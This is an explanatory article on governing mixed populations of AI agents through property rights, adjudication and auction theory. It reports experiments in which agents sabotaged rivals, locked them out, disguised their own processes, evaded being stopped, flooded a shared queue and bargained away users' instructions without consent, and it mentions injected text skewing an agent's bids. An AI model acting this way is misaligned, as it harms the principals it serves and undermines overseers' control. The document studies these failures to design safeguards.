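# Governing mixed populations of AI agents by fixed rules: property rights, courts and market mechanisms

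## What it means to govern agents by fixed rules

An agent is a program, person or organisation that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The AI agents that companies now deploy are mostly language-model agents, which are large language models equipped with software tools. A language-model agent plans a step, carries it out, observes the result and plans again. It works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Principals who have never met increasingly run their agents on the same servers and in the same marketplaces, and the principals' goals often conflict.

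One way to keep order in such a mixed population is to leave the agents' goals alone and fix a few rules about who controls which resource, how control may pass from one agent to another, and who decides when two agents disagree. Property law, contracts, courts and organised markets provide such rules for people, who don't have to share any aims as long as they follow the rules or face penalties for breaking them. The question of whether the same arrangement can govern AI agents is newer, and the experiments on language-model agents are recent.

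### Three agents on one server

An experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, shows how agents can behave without such rules. Researchers started three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (a computer that exists only as software). A fourth machine ran an application's backend, the part users don't see, written in Python. The researchers instructed each copy to migrate that backend to a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each for every model they tested.

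All of the models soon interpreted the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and turned to sabotage. The agents undid rivals' work, locked one another out of the shared machine, stopped one another's programs and disguised their own. They could do this because the researchers had given them administrator rights, which let any of them change anything on the machine, including the other agents' access.

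Anthropic sorted the episodes by four kinds of ending: one agent won by force, meaning it revoked the others' access; all but one gave up; all three agreed on a way out, which counted as a truce; or the agents never settled. Outcomes differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still open when time ran out. Episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some ending within two hours. The 98% figure slightly overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it includes episodes in which an agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and making peace.

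In many of the truces, the agents left written apologies, removed the harmful code, explained where their instructions clashed and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead agreed to hold a tournament, measure how the application performed in each language, and let the winner keep the backend. In one of these, the agent working on Rust had reasoned beforehand that Rust would probably win, and that it should avoid appearing to pick measurements that favoured it. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, objects that the agents' agreement left two of the three users unserved. That is right, but the three instructions contradicted one another, so at most one user could have had the chosen language on that server anyway. The loss to the other two users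 was that they had no say in the decision.

According to the same commentary, the researchers built in much of the conflict. They assigned the contradictory tasks and gave out the administrator rights, and every agent was a Claude model. The percentages therefore describe how a conflict proceeds once it has begun and don't estimate how often conflicts begin.

Conflicts of this sort do occur by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports one that the company found by monitoring its internal traffic. A faulty set-up sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same work directory, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could send. Their task was to solve mathematics problems, and nothing in it set them against each other. Many nevertheless stopped the agents they shared with, and used disguises and decoys to avoid being stopped themselves. They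 also wrongly believed that a filter on their reasoning was shutting them down. This was a single instance of something Anthropic calls very rare, but it suggests that agents can fight without contradictory instructions if they share resources that nobody has divided among them.

A less dramatic failure occurred in another of Anthropic's experiments, in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means to coordinate. They were soon running background programs that requested a place thirty times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. These figures come from only one run, and the damage can't be measured without knowing how many jobs an orderly queue would have accepted. The failure arose because an agent that asks more often improves its own chances and worsens everyone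 else's, even if it means them no harm. Economists call this side effect an externality, meaning an effect on someone who had no say in the action and receives no compensation.

### The parts of a rule-based design

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) write that the rules of an agent society determine which actions agents may take, what information they can see, how conflicts are resolved and what happens after a violation. A design based on property rights sets these rules through five parts, none of which the server had: an assignment of ownership, a transfer rule, a record, an adjudicator and a remedy.

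A property right is an enforceable power to decide on the use of a resource, to exclude others from it and usually to transfer it. If the operator of the server had assigned the backend to the user who wanted Rust, it would have been clear from the start that the Go and TypeScript agents had no right to alter it, and they could have built their versions on their own copies. The assignment would have settled who could choose the backend's language, but not whether Rust was the right choice.

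An announcement alone would not have been enough either. In a further experiment, where swarms of agents built a computer game together, Anthropic told some swarms that one agent was the chief executive and that the rest should take their assignments from it, but this made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues persuasively that this was because the chief executive had a title but no powers, since it could not cancel work or manage a budget. Property rights have the same problem if the owner cannot exclude anyone.

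In those swarms, some agents developed something like ownership without being told to. Between 10 and 80 agents worked for twelve hours on a shared codebase, proposing changes that then had to be merged into the common version. In the runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged very few because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs by working separately. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files and seldom edited anyone else's. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high share of their changes while also working in common files. Keeping to separate files reduced conflicts but also limited joint work, and the games the agents built were poor under every arrangement.

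How much that drawback matters depends on whether the work can be divided among the agents. Engineers at Anthropic found parallel agents easy to manage as long as each could pick a different failing test from a long list. But getting the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, to compile was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Giving each agent its own file helps little when they all need to fix the same bug.

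A transfer rule sets how an owner can sell, lend or give away what it owns. It matters because the first assignment may be wrong. If the Go user needed the backend more than the Rust user did, the Go user could buy it. The Mythos 5 tournament was in effect a transfer, in which two agents signed away claims that belonged to their principals. A rule that made such deals valid only with the principals' consent would have voided it. No transfer rule can guarantee that a worthwhile deal happens, because the parties have to find each other, bargain, and then check and enforce what they agreed. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs, and they can cancel out the gain from the deal. An agent also cannot buy anything unless somebody has given it a budget.

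The record lists who owns what and who did what, and agents can read it but not alter it. On the server, each agent would have learned from it early on that two others were at work. The record would also have made disguise pointless. Some agents planted code that appeared to belong to a rival, which works only where nobody can trace an action to the agent responsible. The mathematics agents could also have used a record to find out that other agents were stopping them. But a record alone cannot prevent an action, so an agent that does not care about being discovered can carry on as before.

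An adjudicator is a court, arbitrator or program that decides whether somebody broke a rule and what the consequence should be. Anthropic writes that agents enter a market with "no court to appeal to". The truces support this, since agents that wanted a ruling had to leave a note and hope a human would read it. With a forum for complaints, an agent could have reported the first overwritten change and waited for an answer.

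Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so human oversight in real time will often be impossible and the guardrails must be in place beforehand. A human judge who answers the next morning is too late for a conflict that ends within two hours. A program can answer at once, but it can also be wrong. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) therefore asks who audits the enforcing machinery and what recourse the parties have when it wrongly blocks an action. Ghoroghi defends such machinery only on the modest ground that an imperfect court is still different from no court.

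The remedy is whatever the adjudicator can order, such as restoration, compensation, a fine or exclusion from the server. Restoring the overwritten backend and the revoked accounts would have undone much of the harm in the experiment, but it would not have recovered the lost hours. A fine would have worked only on an agent or principal with something to lose.

The same parts are simpler for the job queue. The operator can give each agent a ration of, say, 10 requests a minute and let agents trade their rations. This stops the flood of requests, but it does not separate urgent jobs from trivial ones unless trading happens to reveal the difference. Ghoroghi describes a further problem in buildings whose agents draw on a shared reserve of heat or electrical capacity. If a system checks each request separately, and each approval leaves less for the others, agents have a reason to race for the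 reserve. The operator therefore has to divide the capacity itself as well as limit requests.

### Prevention, deterrence and the form of the rules

Prevention is enforcement that makes a forbidden action impossible. On the server, the operator could have withheld administrator rights, and a command to lock out another agent would simply have failed. Deterrence lets the action happen and penalises it afterwards: the operator leaves the rights in place, finds out who locked out whom, and cuts the culprit's computing budget. (Ghoroghi uses the older names from research on software agents, "regimentation" for prevention and "enforcement" for deterrence.)

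Prevention has the advantage of working whatever the agent wants. Deterrence works only if somebody detects the act, traces it to the right agent and can take away something that the agent or its principal values. But migrating code to another language may well require administrator rights, for example to install software, and an operator who withholds them stops honest work along with the sabotage. Prevention also covers only the actions that the operator thought of.

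The wording of a prohibition involves a similar trade-off. A rule, in the strict legal sense, fixes in advance what is forbidden, such as "no agent may change another agent's account". A standard, such as "no agent may interfere unreasonably with another's work", leaves that decision to a judge. A short program can check the rule, but the rule would not cover an agent that stopped its rivals' programs without changing their accounts. The standard covers that agent and tactics nobody has invented yet, but someone has to judge what is unreasonable, and the agents cannot be sure beforehand what the judgment will be. A system of fixed rules can include standards as long as it also fixes who applies them.

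A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions or messages into an outcome. An auction, for example, turns bids into a winner and a price. The Mythos 5 tournament was also a mechanism, and the agent that proposed it stood to gain from the choice of measurements. The contest would have been much harder to skew if the operator had fixed the measurements before handing out the languages. Ghoroghi describes mechanism design, the theory of building such rules, as game theory in reverse, because the designer starts with the desired outcome and works out which game would lead self-interested agents to it. For the job queue, that game might be an auction of places, which would reveal more about urgency than a ration does. Some auctions are strategy-proof, meaning that each agent does best by reporting the truth, whatever the others do.

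### How agents differ

Within an episode, the agents on the server were copies of one model with the same kind of task and the same rights, and they differed only in their target language. Populations in ordinary use will be far more varied, and the variations strain different parts of the design.

The obvious difference between agents is in their goals, but agents with different roles don't necessarily have different goals. Lee and colleagues count an agent's objective as its own only if the agent can pursue it even when it conflicts with the objectives of others or of the whole system. By that test, a planner, a programmer and a reviewer working on one piece of software are not separate parties, and agents on a single project like this need a manager more than property law. The three migration agents were separate parties by the same test.

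Ability matters most in bargaining. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to differ in capability, tools, budgets, computing power and access to good data, and they cite early findings that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. A transfer rule that treats everyone alike can therefore keep moving resources to whoever has the strongest agent, and agents can trade so often that small advantages add up. On the server, Anthropic found that models better at carrying out tasks were not necessarily better at coordinating, and could resort to force sooner.

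The model that agents are built on matters separately from their ability. Agents built on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. When 30 such agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code an identical name. So if one agent exploits a flaw in the rules, most of the others will too, probably at the same time. The flooded job queue looks like an example. Agents built on different models should be less likely to fail together, but their operator cannot assume that a rule tested on one model will work for another.

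The usefulness of property rules also depends on who owns the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who can set the rules. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment on agreed terms, and none of them can control the whole system alone. Open environments have no central authority. If one company had employed all three users of the server, a manager could have cancelled two of the migrations and no one would have needed a property right. Three companies sharing the server would have had to agree on its rules before their agents arrived. Property rules seem most useful in the federated case, because a single owner can give orders and the open internet has nobody to enforce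 an assignment of rights everywhere.

Agents also respond differently to sanctions. A fine can deter an agent that has a budget to protect, and exclusion can deter one whose task depends on access. Damage to reputation is a weaker sanction. People can copy or repurpose an agent at will, as Anthropic notes, so an agent with a bad reputation may return an hour later as a new copy under another name. To be a deterrent, a penalty may have to fall on the principal.

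### Regulating actions and shaping values

An operator who admits outside agents has practical reasons to regulate their actions rather than their goals. The operator can see agents' commands, altered files and requests, but not the goals behind them. The server agents misjudged one another's goals at first, mistaking a conflicting instruction for hostility. Even an operator who could identify every goal correctly could not retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

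The alternative is to shape what each agent values, usually by training the underlying model. The server experiment provides a good argument for doing so. Mythos 5 agents made peace in nearly every episode, while most episodes with the two oldest models ended by force or not at all. None of the models had rules to follow, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

Good dispositions don't prevent every failure. In one case, Mythos 5 agents bargained away two users' instructions, and in another they fought over a work directory while solving mathematics problems. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that groups of agents often lack safety properties that each member has. The job queue is an example, since one agent asking for a place thirty times a second is a nuisance, but many agents doing so cause a breakdown.

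Ghoroghi sensibly treats values and rules as complements. Training shapes one model's inclinations before anyone uses it, while rules enforced as the system runs bind every agent that enters, whoever built it and whatever its inclinations. But how well rules work also depends on those inclinations. Lee and colleagues warn that agents may learn to defeat a turn-taking protocol by flooding the channel, and sellers can keep every written rule of a market and still collude by agreeing on prices, which benefits them at the expense of others. An operator has to write fewer rules when fewer agents look for such gaps. On the server, withholding administrator rights would have removed the easiest way for any agent, whether an old model or a new one, to lock out a rival. The three agents would still have had contradictory instructions, and the most useful thing any of them did about that was to stop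 and ask a human.

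## Theory of mechanisms that need little knowledge of the agents

An operator who wants to give a scarce resource to the agent that needs it most has to find out which agent that is, and asking doesn't help much because every agent has a reason to exaggerate. Mechanism design, the field that deals with this problem, goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the approach to language-model agents. In its account, the designer cannot see what the agents privately know and cannot control what they do. They only choose how the agents' messages determine an outcome and who pays or receives what.

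### An auction in which the truth is the best bid

Suppose a server has one available compute slot, and agents A, B and C value it at 10, 7 and 4. An agent's value is what the slot is worth to its principal, and the operator doesn't know any of these values. In a second-price auction, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's gain is its value minus what it pays. If all three agents bid their values, A gets the slot, pays 7 and gains 3.

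No agent can do better than by bidding truthfully. The table shows A's gain from bidding too low, truthfully and too high against various rival bids.

| Highest rival bid | A bids 6 | A bids 10 | A bids 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wins, gains 6 | wins, gains 6 | wins, gains 6 |
| 7 | loses, gains 0 | wins, gains 3 | wins, gains 3 |
| 11 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, is 1 worse off |

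A's bid decides whether A wins, but the highest rival bid sets the price. If that rival bids less than 10, a bid of 10 wins the slot for less than it is worth to A. A lower bid would either win at the same price or lose the slot. If the rival bids more than 10, a bid of 10 loses, and A could win only by paying more than the slot is worth to it. If the rival bids exactly 10, A gains nothing whether it wins or loses. The argument uses no information about B or C, so it applies equally to them. B could take the slot from A by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 for a slot worth only 7 to it.

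The second-price auction is strategy-proof. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, points out that agents in such a mechanism have no reason to spy on one another, since knowing a rival's bid would not change their own. This is useful in a mixed population. A more capable agent may get better deals by bargaining, but in a second-price auction it cannot outwit a weaker agent that bids its value. The weaker agent still has to know what the item is worth to its principal.

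A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, lacks this property. If A bids its full value of 10, it wins but gains nothing. A does best by bidding just over B's bid, so it has to guess what B will bid. If A expects B to bid 5 and therefore bids 6, but B bids 6.5, B gets the slot even though A values it more.

The second-price auction is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which can also allocate several goods at once or choose among joint plans. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays for the loss its presence causes the others, which is the total value they could have had without it minus the total value they get. In the example, A pays 7 because B would otherwise have had the slot. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*,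 see this payment as a way to charge AI agents for the exact harm they do to others, known as their externality.

Truth remains an agent's best report because the agent's gain is its own value for the outcome, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that the agent cannot influence. The agent therefore wants the outcome with the highest sum of its true value and the others' reports. If it reports truthfully, the mechanism picks that outcome.

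### Wrong beliefs about the agents

Economists can also predict behaviour in a first-price auction, but only by assuming much more. Suppose every agent believes that its rivals' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some common maximum. In the standard equilibrium, an agent with one rival bids half its value, and an agent with three rivals bids three quarters of it. If all agents agree on how many rivals there are, the agent with the highest value wins. But if even one agent is wrong about the number of rivals, the slot can go to an agent that values it less. If A values the slot at 10 and thinks it has one rival, it bids 5. If B values the slot at 7 and thinks it has three rivals, it bids 5.25 and wins.

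*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes the objection that a mechanism should not rely on facts that are common knowledge only inside the designer's model. Economists call this Wilson's critique, after Robert Wilson. The objection is more serious when strangers built the agents, because the operator has little basis for assuming what the agents believe about one another.

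Bergemann and Morris, in *Robust mechanism design*, made the critique precise by asking which outcomes a designer can secure whatever the agents believe about one another and about one another's beliefs. In a wide class of problems, the designer can secure an outcome in this way only if truth is each agent's best report even after it has learned everyone else's information, provided that the others are truthful. When each agent's value depends only on its own information, this condition amounts to strategy-proofness. Intuitively, an agent that could believe anything might be certain of any particular set of rival reports, so the truth has to be best against every such set. The truthfulness condition may not be necessary if payments must balance exactly, so that the operator can neither keep a surplus nor cover a deficit.

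Chung and Ely made a related argument about revenue. They considered a seller who knows how buyers' values are distributed but not what the buyers believe about one another. As *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) recounts, they showed that, under a regularity condition on the distribution, the best strategy-proof auction earns as much in the worst case as any mechanism can. According to *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), Börgers later weakened this defence by showing that some other mechanism never earns less than the strategy-proof one and sometimes earns more. The objection is sound, but it matters more to a seller trying to maximize revenue than to an operator who mainly wants the slot to reach the right agent.

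### How much revenue a simple auction gives up

A seller who knows the distribution of values can usually earn more than a plain second-price auction would bring, typically by setting a reserve price, below which the slot stays unsold. The Bulow–Klemperer theorem limits how much this knowledge can add to revenue. If agents' values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder earns at least as much as the best possible auction without that bidder.

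If agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 12, a seller facing one agent does best by asking for 6. The agent accepts half the time, so the expected revenue is 3. A second-price auction with two agents earns the lower of their values, which averages 4. The best auction for two agents sets a reserve price of 6 and earns 5 on average, while a second-price auction with three agents and no reserve earns 6.

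The proof uses a procedure that runs the best auction for two agents and, if the slot stays unsold, gives it to a third agent for free. This procedure earns exactly as much as the best two-agent auction, and it always hands out the slot. Among all procedures that always hand out the slot to one of three such agents, the second-price auction earns the most, so it earns at least as much as the best two-agent auction.

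The theorem suggests that an operator can gain more by attracting another bidder than by studying the existing ones. But it assumes that the agents' values come from one distribution, which may not hold for heterogeneous agents. For example, an extra agent that values the slot at almost nothing adds almost no revenue. The extra bidder must also be a real competitor, so a second copy of A working for the same principal does not count.

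### Agents that reason only a little

Strategy-proofness helps only if agents act on it by bidding their values, and people often don't. Li explains this by the reasoning that a sealed bid requires. Suppose an agent that values the slot at 10 considers bidding 11. With a bid of 11 it might win at a price of 8 and gain 2, and with a bid of 10 it might lose and gain nothing, so 11 looks attractive. The agent has to compare the bids case by case to notice that whenever 11 wins at 8, 10 also wins at 8.

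In an ascending auction, the price rises step by step and agents drop out until one is left, which pays the current price. Suppose an agent values the slot at 10 and the price is 6. If it quits, it gains nothing, and if it stays and plans to quit at 10, it can't do worse than that. Once the price passes 10, it can't do better by staying than by quitting. The agent therefore never has to compare hypothetical cases.

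Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, against every alternative, its worst possible result from the point where the two first differ is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has such a strategy. Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that an agent can recognise as best when it knows which outcomes each choice may lead to but cannot compare the choices case by case.

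Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four at Ohio State University. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed second-price auction or an ascending one, with prizes worth up to 130 dollars. Over the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of 8.04 dollars in the sealed auction and 3.19 dollars in the ascending one. Over the last five, these errors fell to 4.99 and 1.77 dollars. The sealed-bid errors were large compared with the profit of about 4 dollars that a winner in either auction could expect if everyone bid truthfully.

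The students also divided up four prizes without payments. In one version, they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each student in turn the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, they took turns picking a prize. Although listing the prizes by value was the best strategy, 36% of the games with lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 7% of the games in which students took turns.

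A later experiment, *Obviousness around the clock*, casts doubt on Li's explanation of the auction results. It tested the differences between the two formats separately and found that bidding step by step had no significant effect by itself. Feedback did have an effect, including news that rivals had dropped out, which in theory is irrelevant. Since Li's ascending auction also showed bidders how many rivals remained, its advantage may have come from that display. The experiment with prizes is better evidence for Li's theory because it involved no bidding. For an operator, both explanations favour the ascending format, as long as it gives the agents this feedback.

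An ascending auction also protects bidders from a dishonest operator. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 10 and 7, the operator can invent a bid of 9.90 and charge the winner that amount without the winner being able to tell. In an ascending auction, the operator can pretend that a rival is still bidding, but the last real bidder may then quit and leave the slot unsold. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) studies auctions that maximise revenue and charge only the winners, with bidders whose values are independent draws from one distribution. It finds that the ascending auction is the only strategy-proof one in which the auctioneer has no incentive to cheat in ways that no single bidder could detect.

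Obvious strategy-proofness is a demanding requirement. Li showed that when a mechanism decides only which agents receive something and what they pay, nearly every obviously strategy-proof design resembles an ascending auction or its mirror image for purchases, in which the price falls. (Li's 2019 *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* corrected a corner case of this theorem.) Some useful mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version. One is top trading cycles, a strategy-proof method by which owners swap goods without money, when there are three or more agents. Agents that want to exchange time slots may therefore have to trust a procedure that they cannot easily check. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* notes that a designer who gives unsophisticated agents a more complicated mechanism also loses the ability to predict what they will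 do.

### What no mechanism can do

Auctions are easier to handle than group decisions, because each agent in an auction cares only about what it gets and what it pays. Suppose five agents vote on the programming language of a shared backend, and a tie goes to Rust. Two vote for Rust and two for Go. The fifth likes TypeScript best, then Go, then Rust. If the fifth agent votes honestly, Rust wins the tie, so it can get a result it prefers by voting for Go.

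A different voting rule would not solve the problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when there are at least three options, every option can win, and agents may rank them in any order, any strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one agent's favourite always wins.

The proof starts from a case in which everyone ranks Rust first and Go last, so Rust wins. The agents then move Go to the top of their rankings, one at a time. Go wins once all have moved it, so one agent's change must have switched the result. Strategy-proofness severely limits how the result can respond to further changes, because an agent would misreport whenever that gave it a better result. Adding TypeScript as a third option and rearranging the other agents' rankings shows that the agent who made the switch can make any option win by ranking it first, whatever the others report.

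*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) rightly treats the theorem as a warning not to assume that mechanism design solves incentive problems in general. But a designer can sometimes avoid it by asking a narrower question. If agents are choosing a common limit on requests and each prefers limits closer to its own ideal, the operator can adopt the median proposal. If three agents propose their ideals of 5, 10 and 40 requests a minute, the limit is 10. The agent that wants 40 gains nothing by asking for 100, and asking for less than 10 would lower the limit.

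Trade between two agents has a different limit. Suppose B owns the slot and values it at 7, while A values it at 10. The slot should go to A, but each agent knows only its own value. For A to do best by reporting its value truthfully, the price it pays must not depend on its report, so A should pay 7, the lowest value at which it would still get the slot. By the same reasoning, B should receive 10, the highest value at which it would still sell. Someone else then has to supply the difference of 3 between what A pays and what B receives.

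The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that a cleverer scheme would not remove the deficit. If the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no mechanism can ensure at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that both sides take part willingly and that no outsider subsidises them. Either side can pretend to be less eager than it is. To keep both honest, the mechanism has to leave each at least as well off as pretending would, and on average these rewards add up to more than the value the trade creates.

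A fixed price of 8 needs no subsidy, and A and B would trade at that price. But a buyer who values a slot at 7 would not buy it from an owner who values it at 4. A rule that lets owners sell their rights will therefore miss some good deals even when bargaining costs nothing. The problem shrinks in a market with many buyers and sellers, where a single agent has little influence on the price.

Bidders can also collude. In the second-price auction for the compute slot, A can pay B to stay away. A then pays C's bid of 4 instead of 7, and A and B can share the saving of 3. B has no reason to break the agreement, because A still bids 10 and B would have to pay that much to win. In a first-price auction, A would have to lower its bid to just over 4 to profit, and B could then break the agreement by bidding 5. The second-price rule, which gives a single bidder reason to bid honestly, therefore also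 makes a bidding ring more stable.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, give an example of a VCG auction with two goods. One bidder values the goods at 10 and 9, the other at 9 and 10, and each values the pair at 18. If both are truthful, each gets its preferred good, pays 8 and gains 2. If each instead claims to want only its preferred good, each pays nothing and gains 10.

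Collusion between bidders is hard to rule out in an auction because a price that reflects competition has to depend on the losers' bids, and the winner can pay the losers to bid less. A price fixed in advance avoids this problem, but the operator then has to know roughly what the item is worth.

All of these results assume that the agents interact only through the mechanism. Li remarks that the theory rules out agents paying each other after the auction or throwing bricks through each other's windows. The agents in Anthropic's server experiment could do the equivalent by stopping each other's programs. An auction for the backend would have achieved little while the losers could still stop the winner's programs.

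### One agent under several names

A single agent can also collude with itself by bidding under several names. Suppose an operator sells two compute slots in a VCG auction. Agent D values each slot at 6 and the pair at 12. Agent E needs both slots at once and bids 8 for the pair. If D bids under one name, it wins both slots and pays 8, the value E would have received had D not bid, so D gains 4.

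Now D registers a second name, and each name bids 6 for a different slot. The two names still win. Without the first name, the best outcome for the others would be to give E the pair, worth 8. With it, the others get 6, the second name's value for its slot. The first name therefore pays the difference of 2, and the second name pays 2 by the same calculation. D gets both slots for 4 instead of 8 and gains 8.

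D can go further and have each name bid 8. If either name were removed, the others would still get 8, as they do when it is present, so both names pay nothing. This is risky if D is unsure what E will bid. If E bids 15, the two names still win but pay 7 each, and D has spent 14 on slots worth 12. D therefore has a reason to find out what E will bid, whereas strategy-proofness would have made that knowledge useless.

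Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for several goods can both resist false names and always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. Their argument also works with the numbers above:

- Suppose two separate agents each want one slot at 6, while E bids 8 for the pair. The two agents should win. Each can pay only slightly more than 2, because an agent whose value was slightly more than 2 should also win, and it would refuse to pay more than its value. The two together therefore pay little more than 4.
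- An agent like D, which values each slot at 6, could pose as these two agents. To remove the temptation, the auction must also charge D little more than 4 when it bids under one name.
- An agent that values each slot at only 3, and the pair at 6, should lose to E. But it can claim to have D's values, get both slots for little more than 4, and make a profit.

The operator must therefore either tolerate false names or accept that goods sometimes go to the wrong bidder. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of *m* goods that is proof against false names can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value. That is two thirds for two goods and one fifth for nine.

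False names do not always help a bidder. Suppose D's only rival wants just one slot and values either at 5. Under one name, D takes both slots and pays 5. Under two names, each name deprives the rival of a slot, so each pays 5 and D pays 10. Splitting helped D against E because E valued the slots only as a pair. Yokoo and colleagues showed that false names bring no advantage in a VCG auction if all bidders treat the goods as substitutes, so that a higher price for one good never makes them want another good less. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a related condition that concerns only the other bidders. False names don't help an agent if extra goods are worth less to its rivals, taken together, the more goods they already have. An operator can thus sell identical slots by VCG fairly safely as long as nobody needs several at once, but agents that run large jobs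 often will need several.

Yokoo and colleagues wrote about people who use several e-mail addresses to bid under different names. AI agents make this problem worse because a principal can create a separate copy of its agent for each name. Each copy can have its own account, send its own messages and place plausible bids, so an operator who looks for suspicious accounts may find nothing unusual. Because the copies all work for one principal, they don't have to find members, divide the profits or worry about betrayal, as an ordinary bidding ring does.

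Copying also undermines simpler rules than VCG. If each agent is limited to 10 requests a minute, a principal with ten agents can make 100. Yokoo and colleagues describe a fixed-price sale in which the seller picks the winner at random from everyone willing to pay. Groups of bidders cannot gain by lying about their values, but a bidder who enters under more names has more chances to win. Anthropic's flooded job queue had the same flaw, but with repeated requests instead of extra names.

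One defence is to charge a fee for each name. In the example, D saves 4 by splitting its honest bid, so a fee above 4 for the second name would prevent that. But D saves 8 if both names bid 8, and a fee large enough to prevent this would also keep out honest agents with small jobs. The alternative is to tie every bid to a verified principal, which requires someone outside the auction to decide which agents count as one bidder.

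### Agents whose values depend on the prompt

The theory so far takes each agent's values as given. But a language-model agent's apparent values can change with its prompt (the text that instructs it), and its ability to think ahead is limited. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) tries to model both facts. Guo's agent evaluates all contingencies correctly over a certain number of steps, called its lookahead. Within that range, it departs from its best available choice with probability at most ε. Each prompt gives the agent a probability distribution over possible values, and two prompts can make the same language model rank the same outcomes in opposite orders.

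Guo estimated ε from 500 instances of strategic games with a lookahead of two steps. The estimates were 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.157 for GPT-4, 0.207 for Llama-3-70B and 0.220 for Mixtral-8x22B. The estimate for GPT-4 means that about one in six of its actions may be a mistake. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the estimates are a poor guide to current agents.

Guo concludes from this model that the VCG mechanism fails for language-model agents, because some combination of prompts always makes lying profitable for at least one of them. The proof contains a sign error. Guo subtracts an amount from the agent's gain that Yokoo and colleagues add in their definition of VCG. With the correct sign, the lie is no longer profitable, and truth remains the best report under any single fixed prompt.

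The concern behind the claim is still reasonable. Suppose A values the slot at 10 when its prompt stresses a deadline and at 5 when its prompt stresses costs. Under the second prompt, B wins with its bid of 7, even though both agents bid honestly. Whether that is the right result depends on which prompt expresses what A's principal wants, and the auction cannot determine this. A rival might also insert text into A's input that lowers A's value for the slot, so that A bids honestly and loses. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because it only removes an agent's reasons to misreport the values it has. Tests of matching mechanisms, such as *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), also find that how truthfully LLM agents report depends on the model and the prompt.

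Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead, because they require little lookahead. The thesis bounds the chance that an agent departs from honest play by the sum of the agent's error rate within its lookahead and the chance that a change of prompt reverses its preferences along the way. The second term is at most *T*σ²/δ², where *T* is the number of decisions, σ measures how far prompts shift the agent's values, and δ is the smallest margin by which the honest choice beats the alternatives.

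The formula gives a weak bound for Li's main example, an ascending auction with small price steps, because the auction involves many decisions and *T* is therefore large. The margin can also be zero, since an agent that stays in the auction may end up with nothing, as it would if it quit. In that case the bound guarantees nothing. A sealed bid is harder to reason about, but it is a single decision, so a changing prompt has only one chance to interfere.

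Guo's design avoids long auctions by offering tasks to agents one at a time, each at a stated price that the agent can accept or refuse. An agent with a short lookahead can easily make this choice. But the prices depend on how competent each agent is at each task, so the operator needs information about the agents that a second-price auction doesn't require.

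## Theory of property rights and courts

An auction can decide which agent gets a compute slot, but it does not settle what the winner may do there. Suppose agent A wants to run a job worth 80 to its principal, but the job would use so much of the machine's shared bandwidth that agent B, in the next slot, would lose work worth 50. The rules have to settle whether A has a right to run the job or B has a right to an undisturbed machine.

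### A job that harms a neighbour

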